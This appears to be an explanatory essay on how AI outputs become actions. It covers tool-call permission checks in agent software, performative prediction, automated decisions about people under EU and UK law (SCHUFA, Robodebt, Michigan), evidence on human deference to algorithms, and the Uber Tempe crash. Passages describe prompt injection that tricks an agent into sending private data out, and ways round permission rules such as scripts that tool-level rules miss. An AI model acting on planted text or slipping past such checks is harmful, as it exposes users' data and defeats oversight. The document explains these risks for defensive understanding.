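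People also decide which actions are available. Suppose a clerk can call the customer, at a cost of 5 dollars, and always find out whether the payment is genuine. With the original costs, calling is the cheapest option whenever the chance of fraud is between 0.01 and 0.875, so at 0.10 it is better than either of the first two actions.

An AI agent may decide whether to freeze accounts without a written threshold. The trade-off is implicit in its trained policy, so an overseer can only estimate the threshold from what the agent does.

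### A tool call, step by step

A language model produces text, so it needs other software to do anything else. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." For example, if the agent trying to recover a deposit writes an email to the landlord, other software has to send it.

1. The surrounding application sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. For each tool, the list gives a name and the form its inputs must take.
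2. The model writes a structured request that names the email tool and supplies an address, a subject and a message. It then stops.
3. The application parses the request, which means it separates the tool's name from the inputs.
4. The application checks whether it may run this tool with these inputs.
5. If the check succeeds, the application runs the tool, which passes the message to a mail server.
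6. The application adds the result, such as "sent" or an error message, to the conversation. The model continues from there and may request another tool.

After the second step, the request is still only text. If the application discards it, the landlord receives nothing. The point of execution is between the fourth and fifth steps, or slightly later if the mail server holds messages for a few seconds so that users can cancel them.

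The check itself can have several stages. In Claude Code, they come in a fixed order that Anthropic describes in its documentation for developers:

1. custom programs called hooks, which can block the call;
2. rules that deny certain calls;
3. rules that require confirmation for certain calls;
4. the general permission mode;
5. rules that allow certain calls;
6. a function in the developer's own application, which might ask a person.

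A call that an earlier stage approves never reaches the last stage. If a developer puts a human check at the last stage but also allows every use of a tool, most calls to that tool will skip the check. The last chance for a person to intervene can therefore differ from one call to the next, even within the same agent.

Telling the model not to do something is different from blocking it. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do, while the surrounding software enforces the permission rules. Writing "Never delete files" in a prompt makes the model less likely to request a deletion, but with a permission rule against deletion, the software blocks the request after the model makes it.

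Even such a rule checks only what the software can recognise. For example, a rule that protects a folder covers Claude Code's own file tools and familiar commands, but not a script that opens the files itself. One approved call to run a script can contain hundreds of actions that nobody approved separately. Once the script is running, the last barrier may be a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces.

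Some tools run on the model provider's computers. When Claude searches the web this way, the search has usually finished before the developer's application receives anything, so the developer's last decision about the search was to enable the tool.

### Calls that read and calls that change something

Claude Code lets the model read files in its working folder without asking, but by default it requires approval for editing files and for most other commands, since agents sometimes destroy data by mistake. Reading a file still counts as an action under the execution test, because a machine carries out the call. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also gives fetching information from a website as an example of an action.

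The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, makes a finer division with four labels that toolmakers can attach to their tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Label | What it indicates | If the label is missing, software should assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | It may change something |
| Destructive | Its changes can remove or overwrite things, not just add to them | They can |
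| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | Repeating it is not safe |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties | It does |

Setting a spending limit to 100 dollars is idempotent, since doing it twice leaves the same limit, but paying someone 100 dollars is not. The difference matters when a connection fails and the application doesn't know whether the call went through.

The protocol treats these labels as hints because a tool's maker can lie. A tool labelled read-only could delete files, and if the application skips confirmation for read-only tools, nobody would have a chance to stop it. The Model Context Protocol post therefore recommends network controls or sandboxing wherever someone needs a guarantee. The protocol's specification also recommends that a person always be able to deny a call (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

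A call can also do harm when its read-only label is truthful. Fetching a web page sends its address to someone else's server, and an agent could put a customer's account number in that address. The post also describes what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, encounters text from strangers and can communicate with the outside. A stranger can then write text that tricks the agent into sending the private data out. A tool that searches a user's email is much less dangerous in a session where the agent can't send anything. The effect test works better in these cases than a label on a single tool, because a call's effect depends on everything else the agent can use.

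### When approval becomes a habit

An application that asks a person before every tool call meets the execution test's requirement for approval. The reliance test is whether the person is ever likely to say no. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests to run individual actions but reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents.

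The 97 per cent could mean that people click without reading, or that nearly all the requests are fine. Telling which requires knowing how often people approve requests they should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor measure this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, with no risk that the command would run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests.

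The testers had no valuable code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. But the experiment does measure the rate that matters for the reliance test, which is how often people follow an output when it is wrong. Here it was about 86 per cent.

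Since August 2026, that automated check has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans. A second trained model reviews each call, and most calls run without a person's approval. Under the execution test, this change turned many requests into actions. It made much less difference under the reliance test, because people had already been approving nearly everything.

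### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some predictions influence the outcomes they predict, even though they recommend nothing and no machine carries them out. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call these predictions performative in *Performative Prediction*. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower will default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

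Ordinary training assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, which the model does not affect. With performative predictions, the distribution depends on the model in use. Write *θ* for the model's parameters, *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when people use that model, and *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) for the model's loss, or error, on a case *Z*. The performative risk is

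PR(*θ*) = E[ *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) ], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

This is the model's average error on the data it helped to create. It is hard to minimise because changing *θ* changes both the predictions and the data.

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Each new model *θₜ*₊₁ minimizes average error on data from *D*(*θₜ*), the distribution that results from deploying the previous model. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data that results from deploying it returns the same model.

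Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

Here *ε* is an upper limit on how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit, *γ* is the minimum upward curvature of the loss as the parameters move away from their best values, and *β* is an upper limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Roughly, the condition holds when people react weakly to a change in the model compared with how firmly the data determine the best parameters. Each retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable model by at least a fixed proportion. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle.

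Their numerical example uses a biased coin, but a lender works just as well. Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of applicants. Without any influence from predictions, 70 per cent of the risky group and 30 per cent of the safe group would default. The lender sets interest rates using a model's predictions of default. Each percentage point by which a prediction exceeds 50 raises the actual default rate by a quarter of a point, and each point below 50 lowers it by the same amount, so *ε* = 0.25. The first model learned from data that no model had influenced.

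| Model | Predicted defaults, risky group | Actual defaults, risky group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 70% | 75% |
| Second | 75% | 76.25% |
| Third | 76.25% | 76.56% |
| After many retrainings | 76.67% | 76.67% |

The final model predicts the group's default rate exactly. It also causes nearly seven percentage points of that rate, which an accuracy check would not reveal.

The model with the lowest performative risk is worse for these applicants. It predicts a 90 per cent default rate for the risky group, which pushes the actual rate up to 80 per cent. The prediction is ten points too high, but the average squared error falls from about 0.179 to 0.170 because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. A lender that chose its model by this measure would get a better score by making its customers' outcomes more predictable, even if more of them defaulted. Perdomo and colleagues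 show that stable models and models with minimal performative risk are close together under certain conditions, but neither criterion accounts for what borrowers want.

Later work found further problems with stability. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where retraining meets the condition above but still settles on the model with the highest performative risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) questions the value of predictors that shape outcomes and make predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. A review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), reports that retraining has also reached stable points with neural networks, but warns that some methods may increase bias by favouring models whose data vary less.

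Thresholds are especially troublesome. Imagine an app that publishes the chance of a traffic jam on a certain road. If the figure is 0.5 or more, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. If the figure is lower, they all take the road and it jams. An app that learns from the latest outcome will publish 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove this pattern with the same numbers. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out that such jumps are common when people act on a cutoff. They cite public schools in Wisconsin, which offer extra help to students whose predicted scores fall below a cutoff. Students' chances of graduating jump at that cutoff. The bank's freezing rule also uses a cutoff.

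*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding one stable model can be computationally hard even when people's reactions are only slightly stronger than the condition allows and the loss is a simple squared error.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by switching at random among several models. They show that such a mixture can be stable however people respond, as long as the models come from a "no-regret" algorithm, one whose average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. In the traffic example, the app could publish 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. Its average squared error would be 0.260, compared with 0.250 for the best fixed figure, 0.5, on the same days. The app's developers would have little reason to change its method, although the road would still jam on about half the days.

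This mathematics makes the effect test a matter of degree. If the distribution *D*(*θ*) is the same for every model, so that *ε* can be zero, publishing the prediction does not affect the outcome, as with an eclipse forecast. The more the distribution changes with the model, the more the forecast resembles an intervention.

### Three hard cases

The three tests disagree most clearly in cases where no machine does the final deed.

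- A user asks a chatbot whether to accept a job offer. It advises her to refuse, and she does.
- A model gives a bank a 30 per cent chance of failing within a month, and its operators publish the figure. One depositor in twenty withdraws money, others see the queues and join them, and the bank fails.
- An AI agent writes an email to a landlord and saves it as a draft. The user never sends it.

| Case | Execution test | Reliance test | Effect test |
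| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice the user follows | No | Only if users nearly always follow such advice | Yes, if she would otherwise have accepted |
| Forecast before a bank run | No, for the withdrawals | No | Yes |
| Unsent draft | Yes, for saving it; no, for sending it | No | No, unless someone reads it |

The reliance test depends on a pattern across users, so one user turning down a job doesn't settle it. If only a tenth of users follow the chatbot's career advice, the advice fails the test even for the woman who turned down the job. The effect test applies to her case directly, but it requires knowing what she would have done without the advice, and she may not know that herself.

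The forecast fails the reliance test for a different reason. It included no advice for depositors, and nineteen out of twenty ignored it at first. The small initial reaction was enough because depositors also react to one another. If the operators had let software publish the figure automatically, publication would have passed the execution test, but that test would still have missed the most important fact about it, which is its effect on depositors.

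The draft shows why the execution test needs a named action. The agent changed the contents of a mailbox, which might matter if a flatmate shares it. But the landlord has received nothing, and sending is the step the user can't easily reverse. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* likewise cites messages sent to outside recipients as an example of the few agent actions with irreversible consequences.

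The execution test is the most useful for engineers because it identifies where in the software they can put a check. It is a poor guide to responsibility when a person approves every output. The reliance test is better for that, provided someone measures what people do with wrong outputs. The effect test is the only one that covers the main danger of published forecasts, rankings and advice at scale. It is too broad for granting permissions, since almost any message could change something, and often nobody can establish the effect until it has happened.

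## Decisions about people: when a recommendation becomes the decision

A published forecast can harm people even if nobody meant to decide anything about them, but most organisations that score people do so to make decisions. A lender that turns down a loan or an employer that rejects an application takes an institutional action, meaning one that changes a person's rights, duties or treatment by an organisation. Little happens physically beyond a change to a record and perhaps a letter. It can be hard to establish who decided, because one company may compute the score while another acts on it, and each can say the other made the decision.

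### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders estimates of how likely people are to repay their debts. It groups a person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes she will behave as they have.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023) and described its method in broad terms. It would not say which facts it had used or how much each one counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

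OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018, lost in 2020, and appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's highest court to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them about as seriously. In practice, this bans such decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. In each case, the organisation must provide safeguards.

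The ban applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and its effects are serious enough. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023), the judges found that SCHUFA's scoring met all three conditions. They read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA did this automatically. As for the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

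The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not then demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The lender would have a duty to explain, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The Court of Justice of the European Union therefore held on 7 December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring or grant OQ her loan. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their production.

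The argument about the gap is convincing about who should explain a score, but less so about what counts as a decision. A legislature could close the gap by requiring agencies to explain every score, however it is used. According to Verfassungsblog, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act already comes close to this. The Act requires agencies to disclose a consumer's score for a reasonable fee, along with the main factors that lowered it, regardless of its later use.

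### Following the score in 95 per cent of cases, or in 60

Suppose one bank's final decisions match the score in 95 per cent of cases and another's match it in 60 per cent. The court set no percentage, but 95 fits "almost all cases" much better than 60 does. The score therefore seems to be a decision at the first bank and only one factor among several at the second.

It doesn't follow, because a rate of agreement counts approvals and refusals together. Here is one way 1,000 applications at each bank could produce those rates.

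| Bank | Low scores | Of these, refused | High scores | Of these, approved | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 per cent bank | 50 | 0 | 950 | 950 | 95% |
| 60 per cent bank | 200 | 200 | 800 | 400 | 60% |

The 95 per cent bank lends to everybody, so the scores have no effect on its decisions. The 60 per cent bank refuses every applicant with a low score, and also refuses half of the others for other reasons, such as unsteady income. The Wiesbaden court's finding was about what happens after a low score. On that measure, the score decides the outcome for 200 people at the 60 per cent bank and for nobody at the 95 per cent bank.

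Even if the bank refuses everyone with a low score, that doesn't prove the scores caused the refusals. Its staff might have turned down the same 200 people after reading their files. To find out, the bank could hide the score from staff in a random sample of those cases. If staff still refuse 190 out of 200, the score adds little to what they already know. If they refuse only 60, it is reasonable to say that the score had determined most of the decisions. No lender had to run such a trial in OQ's case, and the Court of Justice relied on the Wiesbaden court's general finding about banks.

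Verfassungsblog raises a more practical problem for SCHUFA. Whether its score is a decision depends on what the buyer does with it, but SCHUFA has duties to inform people that arise before any buyer acts. It may sell the same score to a bank that follows it blindly and to one that barely looks at it. Landlords, employers and insurers use such scores too. The safest course for an agency is to treat all of its scores as decisions. A duty to explain every score would have achieved roughly the same result more simply.

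### The British rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the British data protection regulator, called this a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy.

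The new articles appear in the British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016):

- Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.
- Article 22B keeps most of the old ban for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. An organisation needs the person's explicit consent, or else a contract or legal authority together with a substantial public interest.
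- Under Article 22C, an organisation that takes a significant decision solely by automated means must tell the person about it. It must also let her comment on the decision, get a human to intervene, and contest it.
- Under Article 22D, a government minister can make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, about what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

Under that last power, a minister could declare that a certain kind of quick approval counts as meaningful human involvement, and every decision taken that way would then fall outside Article 22C.

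The ICO published draft guidance on these articles in March 2026. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), defines a decision as a conclusion reached after some consideration or analysis that may influence what happens to a person or engage her rights. Applying a rule that a human has already set may not qualify. If a shop chooses which payment cards to accept and its till rejects the others, the shop made the decision. But if a lettings platform's system analyses someone's rental history, payment behaviour and ratings from landlords, and then blocks her from renting an expensive flat, the system has made a decision because it has evaluated her.

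The exception for human-set rules could exempt a great deal if it is read loosely. A benefits office could argue that its software merely applies rules that officials wrote, even if the software stops thousands of people's payments. The ICO probably doesn't intend this, because *What is ADM?* (2026) also states that automated decision-making need not involve AI or complex algorithms. The best way to reconcile the two statements is to ask whether the program works out something about the person. The till only has to recognise a type of card. A program that infers from tax records what someone earned in a particular fortnight evaluates that person, however simple its arithmetic is. The bank's freezing rule clearly involves an evaluation too, since people chose the threshold of 0.9 but the score is a judgement about the customer. The ICO lists freezing an account on suspicion of fraud among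 the actions that can be significant decisions.

This reading still leaves a difficulty with rules that people set. Suppose a rule stops a payment when the recipient turns 66, and one woman's record has the wrong date of birth. The program infers nothing, but she needs notice and a way to object as much as anyone does.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

According to the ICO, a reviewer should look at the case before the decision takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority and discretion to change the outcome. Typing in the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement, and neither does designing the system, because designers do their work long before anyone knows whom it will affect. The ICO gives an example of meaningful involvement in which a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the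 records and then chooses to issue a warning.

Spot checks are not enough, because the cases nobody checks have no human involvement. If the bank's clerks examine one freeze in twenty, the other nineteen are solely automated decisions.

These criteria are enough to classify most of the bank's possible designs. A clerk who studies the account before deciding whether to freeze it is meaningfully involved, but one who reviews the day's freezes the next morning is too late. It is less clear how the criteria apply if a freeze goes ahead unless the clerk objects within ten minutes. The ICO wants active review in each case, so a freeze that went through while the clerk was at lunch would presumably count as solely automated, while one she had considered and allowed under the same design would not.

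The ICO uses a different term, human *intervention*, for a review that the person affected requests after the decision. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) requires much the same of that reviewer as of one involved from the start. But people have a right to human intervention once a machine has decided, whereas Article 22C doesn't apply to a decision in which a human was meaningfully involved. Applicants therefore have fewer rights under these articles when a careful but mistaken clerk turns them down than when a program does.

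Employers can mistake automated decision-making for decision support. For the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, more than 30 employers agreed to describe their hiring tools between March 2025 and January 2026. The regulator concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), most had thought they were using decision support. The employers had volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings don't show how common the mistake is across the economy.

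The finding casts doubt on some reassuring statistics. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a government survey in which only 1 per cent of British businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO suggests that the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But if employers describe solely automated decisions as decision support, a survey of employers will miss those decisions. Similarly, 84 per cent of organisations using AI say they check its outputs, but "check" can mean anything from rereading the file to glancing at a screen.

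The guidance was still a draft in late 2026. In August, Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reported that the ICO expected to finish it that summer, but the ICO's timetable, *Technology*, gave winter 2026. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

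The EU may loosen its own rule as well. The European Commission has proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. Under an explanatory passage reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the exception for contracts would let a company automate a decision that a contract requires even if a human could have taken it. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported that talks with the other EU institutions would follow. Article 22 had therefore not yet been amended, and the proposed wording could still change.

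### Do reviewers correct the machine?

A clerk can have all the authority and training the ICO asks for and still agree with whatever the system recommends. Several experiments have measured how often this happens.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments on human oversight of AI advice, in which 1,400 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices. Some received advice from a system that discriminated by gender, and others from one programmed to be fair. Participants followed both kinds of advice equally often, so their oversight did not stop the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, which suggests that some of them were not trying to correct this kind of error.

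Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found even stronger deference in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90 per cent of cases. Participants weren't filling real jobs or answering to colleagues, so real recruiters may defer less often.

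Experience only partly protects people from following a wrong recommendation. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 82 per cent. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 per cent of the time. The most experienced were right 46 per cent of the time, so even they failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions.

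People may defer to advice whether it comes from a person or an algorithm. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. This eases the concern that people defer especially to computers, but it doesn't make human review of an algorithm's recommendations any more useful.

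There is also good evidence that people can usefully correct a model's recommendations, much of it from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and a statistical model shows them a risk score. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault and overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the model would have made alone. The gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward would have been 20 per cent under the model, and the workers reduced it to 9 per cent. The workers were plainly not just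 accepting the score, though a smaller gap doesn't prove that their individual decisions were right.

Evidence from bail hearings is mixed on whether judges decide better than algorithms. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation about releasing defendants before trial. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw the algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others. The recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge.

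Simple arithmetic shows why results differ so much. Suppose a machine is right with probability *a*. A reviewer overturns a share *v* of its wrong recommendations and a share *u* of its right ones. If there are only two options, such as freeze and leave alone, the final decision is right with probability

*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*v*

Review therefore improves accuracy only if

(1 − *a*)*v* > *au*

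If a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and is right 90 per cent of the time, 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the errors corrects 40 decisions. If she also overturns 5 per cent of the correct recommendations, she introduces 45 new errors, and the bank would have made fewer mistakes without her. She may still be worth having if the errors she catches are more serious than the ones she introduces. But a reviewer of a fairly accurate machine has to be very selective, which requires information that the machine lacks.

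The wider literature fits this. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. The hotline workers had an advantage over the model because they had heard the caller. A clerk who sees only the fraud score and the data behind it has no such advantage until she calls the customer.

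### Michigan and Robodebt

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS, which searched for fraud by comparing claimants' reports with those of their employers. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could be found to have committed fraud by default. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had no reason to open because they had stopped claiming benefits long before. The penalty could reach four times the disputed sum, plus interest, and the state collected it by seizing wages and tax refunds.

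The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period. The system had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85 per cent of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44 per cent were wrong. Human involvement may have halved the error rate, or staff may have received easier cases. Either way, staff provided little meaningful review, since nearly half of the findings they were involved in were wrong. The state refunded about 21 million dollars and in 2022 agreed to a further settlement of 20 million.

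Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was larger and even simpler. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. The scheme divided the annual total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. A woman might earn 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, lose her job, and then claim benefits while truthfully reporting no income. Averaging would give her 1,000 dollars in each fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and so create a debt. People had to disprove such debts themselves, often with payslips from years earlier. At its height, the automated scheme started about 20,000 investigations of income discrepancies a week, about as many as staff had previously carried out in a year.

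In early 2017, the government acknowledged that about a fifth of the people it had contacted owed nothing. That figure understates the failure, because a debt calculated by averaging alone had no legal basis even if the person owed something. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and had collected about 751 million of it. The government repaid that money and added 112 million in compensation. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another 475 million dollars.

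Neither system seems to have made these accusations because of anything it had learned. Robodebt's central step was to divide annual earnings evenly over the year. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described the Michigan system as using fixed logic trees, and claimants also complained that it spread quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks. Both were automated systems in the strict sense, because officials had specified what would happen in each situation. A program with no autonomy can still harm hundreds of thousands of people if it issues demands faster than anyone can check them.

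Written rules are supposed to have the advantage that people can read them and object. In Australia, government lawyers warned before the scheme began that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but officials went ahead anyway. An opaque model would have made the fault harder to find, but this fault was already known during the four years it took to stop the scheme.

### Notice, reasons, appeal and repayment

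An organisation can often reverse an institutional action, at least formally, by unfreezing the account, reopening the application or returning the money. Much of the oversight can therefore happen afterwards and rely on the affected person, who usually knows best whether the facts are right.

For this to work, she first has to hear about it. Under the ICO's draft guidance *What rights do people have?* (2026), an organisation must tell people about automated decisions when it collects their data, when they ask for their data, and when it takes such a decision about them. When it takes a decision, general wording in a privacy notice isn't enough. The ICO wants the organisation to explain which factors contributed to that particular decision, whether the system profiled the person, and whether another company's data influenced the result.

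People need to know the reasons for a decision to challenge it. OQ had her score but not the facts behind it, so she could not show which of them had counted against her. The Court of Justice returned to trade secrets in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a woman whom a phone company had refused a contract costing 10 euros a month. It held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a system actually used their data. A company claiming secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Robodebt's letters asked people to confirm or correct their annual income without making clear even that the scheme would average it. Someone who confirmed a correct annual figure could therefore end up with a false debt.

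An appeal puts the case before someone who can change the outcome. British organisations must normally respond to a challenge within a month, but can take two more months if the case is complex. Someone refused a credit card can tolerate that wait, but it is too long to help a customer whose frozen account holds this week's rent.

Appeals also correct one case at a time. From March 2017, members of Australia's administrative tribunal, among them the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal to a level where decisions were published. The government kept averaging for more than two years. Each successful claimant escaped her own debt, but the same calculation produced thousands of others. The ICO advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, since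 frequent reversals can reveal a fault in the system. This is good advice, but the reversal rate covers only people who complained. If 1,000 people receive the same wrong decision and 20 contest it, the organisation has to find the other 980 itself.

Repayment often restores only the money. A refund years later doesn't undo a bankruptcy or give someone back the flat she lost because the state had taken her wages.

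All of these remedies depend on the person knowing that there was a decision. Michigan's claimants at least found out when the state took their tax refunds. A job applicant whose CV a program ranked 900th out of 1,000 never hears back and assumes that others were better. In one of the ICO's examples in *What is ADM?*, an insurer infers from drivers' social media posts whether they drive safely and sets their premiums accordingly. The driver sees a price but has no way of knowing that a different one existed, so it would not occur to her to ask for reasons or to appeal.

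The duty to notify her is a weak remedy for this, because the organisation decides for itself whether the duty applies. An employer that believes its software only supports decisions will not send notices about automated ones, and rejected applicants will not learn enough to dispute that belief. SCHUFA likewise avoided having to explain decisions for as long as it could say that it made none.

Someone other than the applicant therefore has to check for mistakes. An organisation or its regulator can take a random sample of refusals, re-examine each from the original evidence and, if it finds a fault, write to everyone the fault may have affected. The ICO is right that spot checks do not make the unchecked decisions any less automated, but they can uncover a mistake that none of the people affected has noticed.

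## Physical action: vehicles and weapons

Most oversight of machines that move things has to happen before or during the action, because a road death cannot be undone afterwards in the way that a state can refund money it wrongly took. In other ways, physical actions are easier to oversee than decisions about people. A car can hit only what is in its path, while a faulty benefits rule can affect thousands of households overnight. Physical action also takes time, because a car has to travel to whatever it hits.

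Engineers can test a machine on a closed track, certify it, confine it to an area and give it brakes that work when its computer fails. In a simple case, a switch on the fence around an industrial robot cuts the power if someone opens the gate, regardless of the robot's learned policy. A moving car has no fence, so a person or a system has to decide in time that it should brake.

### The crash in Tempe

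On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to monitor the car. The car recorded its software's outputs, so the NTSB, the US transport safety board, could compare them with the car's movements.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response |
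| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still, or moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
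| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Repeated reclassification did more harm than any single wrong label, because the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the label. Each time, it lost the record of her steady movement across the road. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane, so it repeatedly failed to recognize that she was crossing.

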